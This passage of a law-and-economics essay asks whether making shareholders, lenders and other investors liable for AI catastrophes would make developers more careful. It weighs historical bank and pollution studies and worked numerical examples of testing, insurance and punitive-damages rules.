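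The limited-liability banks were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over, usually a sign of distress in those years. Including temporary closures and emergency share issues gives the overall figure of 29%. The result held when the economists used national banks in the same states as a further control.

Shareholders paid only after a bank had failed, so their money could not have kept it open, and the difference must have come from how people behaved beforehand. In 1928 the limited-liability banks did not have more debt or less cash than the others, but they may have made riskier loans, or gambled after their first losses. Depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw money from them. That explanation would have no counterpart in AI, because the future victims of an epidemic have no deposits with the developer to withdraw.

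*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares bankers who married before and after New England states passed laws protecting a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Those who married after the laws had less family wealth at stake. Their banks borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, were slower to admit losses, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which makes it less likely that some other change in banking was responsible.

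More cautious bankers could have left good projects without funding. To test this, Koudijs and colleagues checked which of about 1,000 firms in the 1870 census of manufacturers had adopted steam power, an expensive new technology. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more bank capital, whether the bank presidents had married before or after the law. The bankers' caution apparently did not hurt local manufacturers, at least in their adoption of steam power.

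The better-designed bank studies make it likely that people take fewer risks when more of their own money is at stake. But the New England bankers ran their banks, and the managers and directors of Depression-era banks typically owned many of the shares, so neither study provides much evidence about passive shareholders. The results therefore apply more to an AI developer's founders, or to a parent company that directs its subsidiary, than to Amazon or a pension fund.

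Bank debts also differ from AI catastrophes. Depositors had chosen their bank and could leave it. Banks failed often enough for owners to learn what recklessness cost them, and each owner knew in advance the most they could owe. An AI catastrophe would injure people who had no dealings with the developer, might have no precedent, and could cause damage worth several times the owners' wealth. Owners' liability could matter more for AI developers because, without depositors, no one else with money at stake would monitor the developer on the victims' behalf. But it could matter less because of the lack of experience and the size of the harm.

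Bank shareholders' resentment helped to end double liability soon after 1933, when deposit insurance seemed to make it unnecessary. In the Depression they had received bills just when they were short of money, and many had played no part in running the banks. Macey and Miller think ending the rule was a mistake. A legislature that made AI shareholders liable might face the same pressure to excuse them, right after the kind of disaster the rule was written for.

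### Subsidiaries that polluted more

People who live near a chemical plant resemble the victims of an AI disaster more than bank depositors do. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied such plants in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), using the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *Bestfoods*, which made it harder to hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's pollution. Some federal appeals courts had been readier than others to hold parents liable, so the ruling gave new protection to the parents of some subsidiaries and changed little for the rest.

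Akey and Appel compared the two groups before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in equipment that reduces pollution, rather than from higher production.

This is the most relevant finding for AI because the owners were companies, the people at risk had no contract with them, and spending on precautions changed. A parent that cut its AI subsidiary's safety testing because it no longer expected to pay for an accident would be acting similarly. The bank studies show larger effects, but creditors in those cases could protect themselves.

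The size of the effect does not apply to AI catastrophes. Factories release chemicals every day, regulators record the quantities, and a parent company can estimate the cleanup cost. Nobody can use a 5% to 9% increase in emissions to estimate how much more likely an epidemic would be. *Bestfoods* also protected parents that stayed out of their subsidiaries' environmental work, so some of the increase may have come from parents that stopped supervising it. Finally, the study covers parents that controlled their subsidiaries, so it is better evidence about Alphabet, if Alphabet ever put its AI work in a separate subsidiary, than about an investor with 27% of the shares.

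### Small firms in hazardous industries

Companies can also respond to liability by changing their size. In a 1990 study, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that between 1967 and 1980 small firms formed noticeably faster in hazardous industries than the general trend would predict. They took this as a sign that businesses were moving dangerous work into firms with few assets, and concluded that tort liability may be a poor way to control such hazards. Hansmann and Kraakman accept the finding but argue that if businesses split up to exploit limited liability, the obvious response is to reconsider limited liability.

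The better reading depends on who owned the small firms, and Ringleb and Wiggins do not report how many were subsidiaries. Making shareholders pay would remove the advantage of splitting up only if larger companies owned most of these small firms.

The hazardous-waste industry gives some support to Hansmann and Kraakman's view. In the 1970s it consisted largely of small firms with very little capital. A 1976 law required them to hold minimum assets or insurance. A 1980 law made the owners and operators of waste sites liable for cleaning them up, and courts sometimes extended this liability to parent companies, lenders and customers. By 1991 the industry had fewer, larger and better-funded firms. Hansmann and Kraakman credit the two laws together, so the case does not show what wider liability would have done alone. The law professor George Dent thought wider liability had pushed the industry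 towards smaller firms, but Hansmann and Kraakman say he is wrong.

Experience in the waste industry suggests pairing owner liability for AI developers with a minimum level of assets or insurance. This would help most with small firms that specialize in risky work, such as further training an existing model for laboratory biology. It would make little difference for a developer that already has $100 billion but could cause $5 trillion of harm.

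### The $4.3 trillion estimate

LoPucki cites a much larger number in his case against limited liability. He writes that the law professor Michael Simkovic conservatively estimated that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion in risks and losses to other people in 2017, about 20% of the American economy.

The figure comes from Simkovic's *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (2018), which drew on existing estimates of negative externalities, meaning harm that a business does to people outside it, such as industrial pollution. Simkovic's introduction puts the known harms at between 5% and 20% of the economy each year, or about $1 trillion to nearly $4 trillion for 2017. LoPucki's figure is at the top of that range or slightly above it, so it is not really "conservative".

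The estimate also counts much more than unpaid damages. If a profitable factory's legal emissions give children asthma, the estimate counts that harm, but abolishing limited liability would not help the children unless a court first ordered the factory to pay. The same is true when victims cannot prove which factory harmed them. The $4.3 trillion is therefore a rough measure of all the harm that businesses do to outsiders. Limited liability causes only part of that harm, and neither LoPucki nor Simkovic's introduction estimates that part separately.

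The figure is also of little use for AI, because it covers known harms, which cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened. Simkovic's account of how such harms come to light is more useful. People inside an industry usually recognize a danger years before regulators do. Many tobacco company scientists believed in the 1950s that smoking was harmful, but in 1999 the industry was still denying that anyone had proved it.

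Simkovic would therefore charge companies for limited liability and let them decline to buy it. Since owners would pay if they knew their business was dangerous and decline if they thought it was safe, regulators could focus on the industries where most companies paid. Regulators would probably learn little from AI developers' choices, because almost any investor would pay to avoid a share of a $5 trillion bill, however unlikely.

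## Whether wider liability would deter catastrophic AI risk

A short formula captures Shavell's point about judgment-proof companies. A company chooses how much to spend on precautions, *x*, so as to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*D*, *W*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of a disaster once the company has spent *x* on precautions, *D* is the harm the disaster would do, and *W* is the wealth available to compensate victims. The company takes into account only the smaller of *D* and *W*, while society bears all of *D*. Making owners liable raises *W*, so a company that acts in its owners' interests should take more care.

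Suppose the developer is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. Further testing would cost $1 billion and halve that chance, reducing society's expected loss by $2.5 billion (0.05% of $5 trillion). But victims could recover only $500 billion from the developer, so testing would reduce its expected liability by only $250 million. The developer will therefore skip the testing.

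Under a pro rata rule, the strategic investor with 27% of the shares would owe another $1.215 trillion. The testing would then be worth about $0.86 billion to the two companies together, still too little for them to pay for it. They would do so only if victims could collect at least $1.5 trillion, a third of the $4.5 trillion in excess damages. Since the nonprofit has almost no money, staff and other investors would have to supply the remaining $285 billion, about 13% of what they would owe.

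The formula leaves out the owners' losses from a disaster other than damages. Bankruptcy would wipe out shares worth $1 trillion, twice what victims could recover from the company. Counting that loss, the testing is worth $0.5 billion to the owners under limited liability and $1.11 billion if the investor is also liable, which is just enough to justify it. Investor liability can therefore change a decision when the costs and benefits are nearly equal, but nobody knows how many real safety decisions are like that.

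### Which disasters it would affect

Investor liability makes no difference when the developer can pay for all the harm itself. Above $0.5 trillion in harm, the investor owes 27 cents of each further dollar of harm until its money runs out. The table shows what the same testing would be worth for disasters of different sizes, counting only damages.

| Damages | Value to society | Value to the developer alone | Value with the investor liable, if it can raise all its wealth | Value with the investor liable, if it can raise half |
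|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 trillion | $0.15 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.15 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.32 billion |
| $5 trillion | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.86 billion | $0.86 billion |
| $10 trillion | $5 billion | $0.25 billion | $1.53 billion | $0.93 billion |
| $50 trillion | $25 billion | $0.25 billion | $1.62 billion | $0.93 billion |

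The rule works best on harms that the developer can't pay for but its owners can. For the hypothetical developer, that range starts at $0.5 trillion and ends between $5.6 trillion and $10.6 trillion, depending on how much the investor can raise. Above that range, the investor still has more reason to take care than it would under limited liability, but that reason doesn't grow with the size of the disaster. If the investor can raise only half its wealth, the prospect of damages never justifies spending $1 billion on testing, even when the benefit to society is 25 times the cost.

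Joint and several liability would have a stronger effect inside the band. After the $5 trillion disaster, victims could take everything the investor had, so the testing would be worth $1.6 billion to the two companies.

### Winning in court

These figures assume that victims are certain to win. If they had a 50% chance, the testing would be worth $0.43 billion instead of $0.86 billion to the developer and the investor. If their chance were below 40%, the damages would not justify the testing even if shareholders could pay them in full.

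AI developers hold much of the evidence that victims would need to prove their case. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that many AI labs reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for others to establish liability easily. The Future of Life Institute proposes strict liability partly because it considers proving negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" for victims. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, also favours strict liability, comparing frontier AI to activities already subject to it, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

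Others have more confidence in existing law. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to restrain AI companies. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the rule for companies that develop and release AI models.

Negligence can give a developer a stronger reason than strict liability to take a particular precaution. Under strict liability, the developer pays for a disaster whether or not it did the testing, so it gains only from the lower risk. Under negligence, doing the testing might also free it from liability altogether. If the developer and the investor skipped the $1 billion testing, their expected liability would be 0.1% of $1.715 trillion, or about $1.7 billion. If they did the testing and a court accepted it as reasonable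 care, they would owe nothing, so they would pay for the testing. If only the developer were liable, its expected liability would be $0.5 billion, and it would still skip the testing.

Negligence loses this advantage if victims cannot show which tests the developer skipped, or if the court doesn't know which tests a careful developer would have run. It also gives developers less reason to hold back a model that remains dangerous after careful testing. Strict liability handles both problems better because the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careful.

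### Collecting after the disaster

A disaster could also shrink the wealth available to compensate its victims. Suppose an epidemic cut the value of the strategic investor's other assets by 40%, from $2.73 trillion to $1.64 trillion. It would still have enough assets to pay $1.215 trillion, but if it could raise only half their value, victims would collect about $0.82 trillion, and the testing would be worth $0.66 billion to the two companies instead of $0.86 billion. Many shareholders would also be selling assets at the same time to pay what they owed, which would push prices down further. Shareholders who had moved their money out of reach beforehand would pay even less.

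Hansmann and Kraakman expected few shareholders to become insolvent, because an investor who lost money on one company would still have the rest of the portfolio. That expectation is reasonable when an asbestos manufacturer fails, since most other companies are unharmed, but much less so when a disaster closes factories and offices around the world. A rule that requires payment only after a disaster cannot deter one that destroys the courts or markets through which victims would collect.

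But an investor with so much to lose already has a reason to prevent the disaster. A 40% fall would cost the strategic investor about $1.1 trillion, so the testing would save it roughly $0.55 billion on average even without liability. Large diversified funds are in a similar position, since an epidemic would hurt nearly everything they own. Liability adds most to the incentives of an investor whose other wealth would survive the disaster, and that investor is also the easiest to collect from.

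### Pricing a remote risk

Investors can respond only to risks they know about. Hansmann and Kraakman expect that liable shareholders would demand much more information about dangers to third parties, and that managers and outside analysts would supply it. Liability insurers already assess such risks and could sell their assessments to investors.

Even well-informed people disagree widely about the odds of an AI catastrophe. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk of catastrophe between 10% and 25%. No court could impose liability after extinction, but estimates for smaller disasters are unlikely to be much firmer. An investor with a $270 billion stake who thought the model had a 1 in 100 chance of causing the $5 trillion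 disaster would face an expected liability of $12 billion. One who thought the chance was 1 in 100,000 would face an expected liability of $12 million and might not read the safety report.

Investors may also overreact to a small risk of liability. Hansmann and Kraakman cite research suggesting that people tend to overestimate very small probabilities, though they are unsure whether this applies to investing. They treat parent companies as neutral towards risk, partly because a parent's assets are usually large compared with the damages. But a bill of $1.215 trillion would take about 45% of the strategic investor's remaining wealth, so the investor might pay more for safety than it would save on average.

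Even if the shares were priced accurately, managers would learn little from the price about a single precaution. The testing is worth $0.86 billion to the two companies, which is less than 0.1% of the developer's market value, and ordinary trading could easily hide a change that small. An index fund would have no reason to study the tests. A strategic investor is better placed because it can ask for the results before it invests.

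Armour and Gordon (2013) argue in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* that the share price is a faulty guide for managers of banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. They propose making directors and officers liable. Shareholder liability is meant to correct the share price instead, which it can do only to the extent that investors understand the danger.

### Whether managers would respond

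Most shareholders of a listed company never make a safety decision. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that shareholder liability would still influence managers, because markets already press them to keep the share price up. If the price reflected the full cost of possible damages, managers would have as much reason to consider those damages as any other cost. If managers ignored them, investors would demand a higher return, and fewer dangerous companies could raise money.

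A sceptic could reply that managers care about bankruptcy but not about what shareholders owe afterwards. A chief executive might lose their job after a $5 trillion disaster whether or not shareholders are liable. Hansmann and Kraakman think this view implies that businesses would behave no differently as nonprofits, which they say most evidence and scholarship contradict.

That answer is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose boards do not depend on the votes of ordinary shareholders. Their directors may care about safety for reasons other than money, but in that case shareholder liability would add less to their caution.

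Shareholders can probably influence managers more effectively through pay than through votes. *Intraportfolio Litigation* (2011) argues that shareholders find it too costly to police managers directly and have to rely on incentives such as pay tied to the share price. Staff at AI developers often own shares, so a pro rata rule would make them liable too. A manager with 0.01% of the invented developer would lose $100 million of shares in a disaster under limited liability. Under the pro rata rule, the manager would also owe $450 million after the $5 trillion disaster and would probably lose everything else they owned.

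Such a manager might become too cautious and refuse to release models that would do far more good than harm. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that managers in dangerous industries are generally too careful, because many of the worst harms appear ten or twenty years later, after the managers have moved on. An AI model might cause a disaster within months of its release, when its managers are more likely to still be at the company. The company could adjust their pay to offset excessive caution, but it would first have to decide how much caution is appropriate.

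Competition can also make testing more expensive for a developer than for society. Friedman describes a race in which each company fears that slowing down will let its rivals get ahead, and cites Elon Musk, who said he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots but now had his "pedal to the metal". If testing delayed the model and rivals gained $1 billion of profit at the developer's expense, the developer's cost of testing would double to $2 billion. Society would lose much less, since most of that profit would just go to rivals instead. If liability were the owners' only reason to test, they would then approve the testing only if victims could collect at least $3.5 trillion, or 78%, of the excess damages. A law that covered every developer would reduce the problem by making rivals more cautious too, but it would not remove the advantage of finishing first.

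An investor could get around some of these obstacles by requiring the testing in its contract and withholding money or chips until the developer had done it. The historical evidence from banks and chemical plants is also strongest for owners who ran or controlled the business. But a developer that many investors want to fund could take money from one that set fewer conditions, perhaps a lender with no liability.

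### When liable financiers make accidents more likely

Economists began to study financiers' liability closely after American courts made some banks pay for their borrowers' pollution. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) found that making lenders liable can increase the number of accidents. In the model, an owner with limited wealth borrows money and then chooses a level of care that the lender cannot see.

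Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, explain how making a lender liable can lead a firm's owner to take less care. The owner's care depends on how much better off they will be if there is no accident. A liable lender charges more to cover its risk, but it can collect the extra money only if there is no accident, because an accident leaves the owner with nothing. The higher charge therefore reduces what the owner gains by avoiding an accident.

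Making lenders and shareholders liable could weaken a founder's incentive to take precautions. Suppose the founder of a small AI company will make $10 billion if its model causes no disaster and nothing if it does, and the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000. A lender that became liable for $1 trillion would charge about $1 billion more, payable only if there was no disaster. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $5 million to the founder without the extra charge and $4.5 million with it. If the lender were liable for $5 trillion, the precaution would be worth only about $2.5 million. A liable shareholder could have the same effect by demanding more shares for its money, which would leave the founder with less to gain from the company's success.

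Pitchford concludes that lenders should be liable for only part of the damage, or that the law should require owners to invest a minimum amount of their own money. Boyer and Laffont object that Pitchford's model treats the owner's wealth as fixed. If a lender can lend only to owners rich enough to pay for an accident, the conflict between compensating victims and preventing accidents disappears. No owner is rich enough to pay for an AI catastrophe, so the objection is weaker here.

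The result also depends on who has more bargaining power. In Pitchford's model, lenders compete and only cover their costs. Balkenborg (1997), in *Bargaining power and the impact of lender liability for environmental damages*, found that when the lender has strong bargaining power, making it liable alongside the firm is better for society than making the firm liable alone. Such a lender keeps most of the profit, and liability gives it a reason to share more with the owner to encourage care. In a reply to critics, Pitchford (2001) accepted that bargaining power and deep pockets reduce the harmful effect, but found that it can persist when the firm has several ways to affect the risk.

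Investor liability therefore looks better suited to a start-up that depends on one cloud company for its chips and money than to Anthropic, which has several large suppliers and can raise billions from the public. At Anthropic, the founders and staff would probably bear more of what investors charge for the added liability, even though they are the people the rule is meant to make more careful.

Boyer and Laffont (1994) gave a similar warning, with a different argument, in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, a working paper published in a journal in 1997. In their model, a bank finances a firm that has no money of its own and can take care to reduce the chance of a costly accident. If the bank can see the firm's profits and precautions, making the bank fully liable leads to the right amount of both lending and care. If the bank cannot see the precautions, it has to reward the firm for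 avoiding an accident, because it cannot fine a firm that has no money.

The reward a bank pays to encourage care is a cost to the bank, but for society it is mostly a transfer between companies, so the bank is too reluctant to pay it. Under full liability, the bank turns down some worthwhile projects and finances others without paying enough to encourage care. Partial liability often does better. In some cases, though, the liability needed to encourage care is so high that the bank refuses to lend, and the government would also have to subsidize the project.

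The reward needed to motivate a precaution becomes enormous when a disaster is unlikely. If the strategic investor could not see whether the developer had done the $1 billion of testing, the developer's owners would have to be at least $2 trillion better off without a disaster than with one, because the testing lowers the probability of a disaster by only 0.05 percentage points. The threat of losing the company provides $1 trillion of that, but the investor would have to promise the other $1 trillion as a bonus, which is absurd. Investor liability can therefore do little to encourage precautions that the investor cannot check, such as searching hard for dangerous abilities rather than stopping at a reassuring result.

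*Environmental Risks*, a paper from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, finds that banks are more willing to refinance a firm after an accident if they are liable for the harm. An AI investor facing a large bill might likewise keep the developer in business so that its future profits could help pay it. Managers who expected such a rescue would have less to fear from a disaster.

Wider liability may also change which companies work together. Boyer and Laffont describe a model by the economists James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman in which liability extends from manufacturers to the retailers that sell their products. In the model, rich retailers buy from well-funded manufacturers, while poor retailers buy from poorly funded ones and leave victims unpaid. Joint and several liability makes this sorting more likely, because a rich retailer does not want to pay a poor retailer's share. A rich cloud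 company could similarly avoid developers whose other owners had no money, which would include any developer with a large nonprofit shareholder.

Investors can enforce only the precautions they can see, so a regulator might do better by requiring those precautions directly. *Extended liability for environmental accidents* (Hutchinson and van 't Veld, 2005) compares the two approaches for firms that can take both visible and hidden care. It finds that making business partners liable led firms to bear the full cost of accidents but did not produce the ideal level of care, and that regulating visible care alone did better.

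Hiriart and Martimort (2005) argue in *The Benefits of Extended Liability* that liability is more useful when a regulator cannot control the contracts between a firm and its partners. A powerful partner may write a contract that discourages care, and the threat of a large fine can prevent this if the partner has enough money to pay. AI developers' computing and revenue-sharing agreements are a plausible example of such contracts, because a regulator can more easily require a test than judge whether a cloud company's revenue target encouraged the developer to rush it.

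### Insurance, rival developers and near misses

Other ways of dealing with a judgment-proof developer do not depend on its shareholders. The table shows how they apply to the same $1 billion of testing and $5 trillion disaster, again counting only damages, premiums and other payments the law requires.

| Rule | Value of the testing to the developer | Value to others who might press for it | Main condition |
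|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $0.25 billion | None | |
| Pro rata liability for the 27% investor | $0.25 billion | $0.61 billion to the investor | The investor can pay and can influence testing |
| Compulsory insurance of $20 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.01 billion to insurers | Insurers can check the testing |
| Compulsory insurance of $5 trillion | $2.5 billion, through a lower premium | None after the lower premium | Somebody sells the cover |
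| Shared liability among developers | $0.25 billion | $2.25 billion to rivals | Rivals can pay and act together |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Up to $2.5 billion | None | Near misses happen and courts award enough |

Compulsory insurance would work well if cover were unlimited. A fair premium for the $5 trillion disaster would be $5 billion, and the testing would halve it. But companies now arrange at most about $20 billion of cover, and at that limit the testing would save insurers only $10 million on average. Insurers would have little reason to offer much of a discount for it, although they could still refuse to insure a developer that skipped it.

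A law could also allow a guarantee from a rich backer in place of insurance. Feess and Hege, in *Environmental Harm and Financial Responsibility*, find that requiring such cover from an insurer or a lender can produce the ideal level of care in some conditions where ordinary lender liability does not. If the strategic investor had to guarantee $1.5 trillion of the invented developer's damages before the developer could release the model, the testing would be worth $1 billion to the two companies, exactly what it costs. The investor would remain bound by the guarantee even if it later sold its shares. If it refused to give the guarantee, the developer would have to find another backer or keep the model off the market.

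Under Friedman's proposal, the other frontier developers would pay the $4.5 trillion that the hypothetical developer could not. They would normally owe nothing until the responsible company had used up its own money, so that company's incentive would stay at $0.25 billion. Friedman also considers letting rivals pay sooner to save a company that was close to an important safety breakthrough. Earlier payment would make the company less careful unless it had to repay them, for example through a loan, one of the safeguards Friedman suggests.

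If four rivals shared the excess damages equally and could pay them, the testing would save each rival about $0.56 billion on average. None would pay the missing $0.75 billion alone, but any two could split it and still save money. Each would prefer to let the others pay, so they would need an agreement. Friedman suggests that developers could set up a joint insurance fund that charges safer members less, and that the law could exempt their safety agreements from competition rules.

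Friedman's formula divides the bill according to measures of company size, so a developer would not reduce its share by testing its models more thoroughly. Unless the formula also counted safety work, it would reward companies for being smaller rather than more careful. Friedman acknowledges that the proposal also depends on courts finding the responsible developer liable.

Weil has also proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a model caused a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the risk of a disaster whose victims could never have collected compensation. Suppose skipping the testing also created a 5% chance of such a near miss. A $45 billion award after each near miss would then cost a developer that skipped the testing $2.25 billion on average, which equals the expected harm that the testing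 would prevent and the developer could not pay for. The developer in this example could afford the award, and it would then do the testing without any help from its investors.

This is the only one of these rules that could make a developer pay for the risk of human extinction, because it would collect the money after a near miss, while there were still courts to collect it. It fails if no near miss comes before the disaster. In the example, the developer could pay at most $0.5 trillion, so the award could be large enough only if a near miss were at least nine times as likely as the disaster the testing prevents.

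Courts would also have to award far more than they do now. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has said that awards more than about nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. If the near miss did $100 million of harm, a $45 billion award would be 450 times the ordinary damages. The jury would have to base the award on an estimate of how likely a disaster had been, and experts might disagree about the odds by a factor of a thousand.

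## What wider liability would cost

Making owners pay for disasters would make it more expensive to raise money for AI. Hansmann and Kraakman favor this effect because they think a company's share price should reflect the harm it may do to strangers. Much of the extra expense would be a loss that potential victims bear today. Moving that loss to shareholders would leave society no poorer, but wider liability would also create new costs.

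Suppose the hypothetical developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster, which would leave $4.5 trillion of damages unpaid. The expected excess damages are $4.5 billion a year, or 0.45% of the developer's market value. A pro rata rule would raise the return investors want from 10% to about 10.45%. On $80 billion of new shares, that adds $360 million a year. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, investors would want only 0.045 percentage points more. With a 1 in 100 chance, they would want 4.5 points more and the developer might struggle to raise money at all, but its expected harm would be $50 billion a year.

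The table lists the additional costs that wider liability would bring. Except for the insurance figure, the rates are guesses chosen to show which costs could matter.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount per year | Is it a new loss to society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess damages | 1 in 1,000 chance of $4.5 trillion | $4.5 billion | No, victims bear it now |
| Risk premium | Half the expected damages | $2.25 billion | Partly |
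| Insurance loading | Another $20 billion of cover | $7 million | Yes |
| Lawsuits and collection | 10% of the excess damages | $450 million | Yes |
| Restructuring | Strategic investor pays 0.2% of its stake to escape | $540 million | Yes |

The risk premium is what investors charge for uncertainty, on top of the average loss. It could be large, because investors might have to pay for an AI disaster just as the rest of their portfolios were falling. But victims bear uncertainty too, and a family that could lose its home and its main earner is usually less able to bear it than a fund is. The premium is therefore a new loss only to the extent that shareholders bear the risk less well than victims do.

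Loading is the part of an insurance premium that covers the insurer's costs instead of claims. Hansmann and Kraakman cite 1984 data that put it at 27% of premiums. Total loading on cover for catastrophic AI harm would be small because insurers sell so little of it. Restructuring by investors to limit their liability is the most wasteful cost, since they would pay bankers and lawyers every year and victims would collect less as a result.

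If the investor stayed liable, the new losses would be about $460 million a year plus part of the risk premium. The $1 billion of safety testing discussed earlier would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, a net gain of $1.5 billion. One such precaution a year would justify the rule's cost if less than about half of the risk premium was a real loss.

### How investors priced liability in Canada

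The best modern evidence on that premium comes from Canadian income trusts, listed businesses organized as trusts to save tax. Their investors did not clearly have limited liability until several provinces granted it between 2004 and 2006. *Does Limited Liability Matter?* (Koskinen, Nguyen and Pandes, 2021) compared about 70 trusts with 250 ordinary companies, which the new laws did not affect.

When news of Alberta's law broke, Alberta trusts gained 1.1% over three days. Ontario's law, which trusts from other provinces could also use, raised the value of trusts in both provinces by just over 2%. Pension funds and other institutions then bought more of the trusts, and the trusts raised and invested more money. The effects were stronger for energy trusts, which need more capital and can cause environmental disasters.

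The trusts' contracts had to include a clause protecting investors, so the main remaining risk to investors was probably tort claims, as it would be under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule. Some lawyers thought this risk very remote, and nobody had brought a major lawsuit against a listed trust. Investors therefore seem to have discounted the trusts by much more than the damages they could expect to pay. A 2% loss of value would cost the hypothetical developer's shareholders $20 billion.

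Some of the later buying may instead have come from funds that track Canada's main share index, which would have had to buy the trusts when the index began to admit them in 2005. The index had previously excluded them because of the liability problem. The trusts' investors also faced a vague legal risk, whereas a statute could specify exactly what fraction shareholders would owe.

Older evidence on trading is mixed. In an article also called *Does Limited Liability Matter?*, Acheson, Hickson and Turner (2010) found that liability rules made no apparent difference to how easily investors traded the shares of nineteenth-century British banks. Koskinen and colleagues cite Bargeron and Lehn (2017), who found more trading in Californian shares after the state adopted limited liability.

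Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that small investors would leave the stock market. People risk unlimited damages every time they drive, and few buy insurance with exceptionally high limits. Nervous investors could also switch to mutual funds or bonds. The comparison with driving works better for a small chance of owing a quarter of a portfolio than for a chance of owing several times its value.

### Losing the investors who pay attention

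A pro rata rule would be hardest on investors with a large stake in one company. A fund worth $3 trillion that owned 1% of the developer would owe $45 billion after the $5 trillion disaster, which it could easily survive. The strategic investor, which owns 27%, would owe $1.215 trillion. To avoid that risk, it might sell most of its shares to a few dozen funds, none of which would have enough at stake to study the developer's safety tests.

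Hansmann and Kraakman expect this loss of supervision to be small, and note that a large owner also has some power to reduce the risk it bears. As remedies, they suggest that states could relax the laws that make takeovers difficult, and that courts could award smaller damages where owners with concentrated holdings would have to pay.

Neither remedy suits AI developers well. Easier takeovers would not help much at OpenAI or Anthropic, where ordinary shareholders cannot elect most of the board. Reducing damages would favour the shareholder best able to pay them. If a court halved the strategic investor's portion after the $5 trillion disaster, the victims would lose about $608 billion. The better answer is that Amazon and Google influence Anthropic mainly through their computing contracts, so they could sell every share and still ask for test results as a condition of supplying chips, though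 they would have less reason to ask.

### Who would own the developers instead

Shares in AI developers would tend to move to holders whom courts could not reach or who had little to lose. Hansmann and Kraakman expect this to cause losses even if no disaster happened. The new owners might be worse at running the business, they would rely too heavily on debt, and a few people would carry risks that the stock market now spreads among millions. If the buyer were a foreign government's investment fund, the United States might also worry about that government's influence over an important technology. Limiting liability to those who control the developer would avoid most of these transfers.

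Wider liability might also concentrate AI development in a few very rich companies. A higher cost of capital would affect a start-up that depends on new investors at its next fundraising, but it would not immediately stop a company that can pay for training models from its own profits.

Present law, however, favours the company with less money. The developer could pay only $0.5 trillion of the damage from the $5 trillion disaster, so its expected liability is $0.5 billion a year. A $3 trillion company that trained the same model in its main business and could raise half its value would have an expected liability of $1.5 billion a year. Under a pro rata rule, either company and its shareholders would together have an expected liability of $5 billion a year, if all of them could pay.

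Easterbrook and Fischel defended limited liability partly because it lets large businesses that can pay their debts compete on equal terms with small ones that cannot. LoPucki replies that this amounts to arguing that neither should pay. Hansmann and Kraakman similarly argue that small firms survive on a subsidy from their victims when they cannot buy enough insurance and their owners will not risk their own money. They see no reason to assume that society needs such firms. A larger listed company could take over the work, even if somewhat less efficiently.

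Wider liability could reduce competition. If only three companies could afford to develop advanced models, they could charge more and would have more political power, though they might also race each other less. The rule could also shift work towards the companies that respond to it least. For instance, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's votes, so other shareholders who feared a huge bill could sell their shares but could not make him slow development.

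### Charities, staff and pension savers

The nonprofit that owns 26% of the developer would owe $1.17 trillion after the $5 trillion disaster and could pay almost none of it. If it had put $20 billion into other investments to fund medical research, the victims could take that money and the research would stop. Before a disaster, the expected cost would be only $20 million a year, but the trustees might still spend the money quickly or sell the nonprofit's shares in the developer, which could weaken its control over the company. Charities that received shares from Anthropic's founders would have the same reason to sell at once.

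A legislature could exempt charities. Victims would lose little, since a charity whose wealth is mostly in the failed company would have few other assets to pay them with. But rich shareholders might put their shares in the name of friendly foundations, so the exemption would have to cover only shares that the charity really owned and profited from.

Staff are in a worse position than most shareholders, because their jobs and savings depend on the same company and they may be unable to sell their shares before it goes public. An office manager with $100,000 of shares would lose them in the $5 trillion disaster and owe another $450,000. The developer could pay its staff in cash instead, but then they would share less in its success. It could also give them options to buy shares later, which would carry no liability until used. Options would protect the office manager, but they would also protect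 the chief executive unless the law counted them as shares.

An exemption for small holdings would be simpler. If staff with less than $1 million of shares each together owned 2% of the company, exempting them would cost victims at most $90 billion of the $4.5 trillion. The actual loss would be much smaller, because many of these people could not pay what they owed.

Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that insurers or stockbrokers might sell small shareholders cover for their whole portfolios. The cover could even be unlimited, as British motor insurance for injuries was when they wrote. This would work for scattered claims from ordinary industrial accidents, but after a single AI disaster every policyholder would claim at once.

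Pension savers have less to fear, except from the largest disasters. Someone with $200,000 in a fund with 1% of its money in the developer would lose $2,000 if the shares became worthless, and their share of the fund's liability would be another $9,000. If a disaster hurt most of the country, many savers would also be victims, and the courts would take money from their pensions to pay them damages, minus lawyers' fees. The transfer does more good when the harm falls on people who own few shares, including people in poorer countries.

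### Lost benefits from AI

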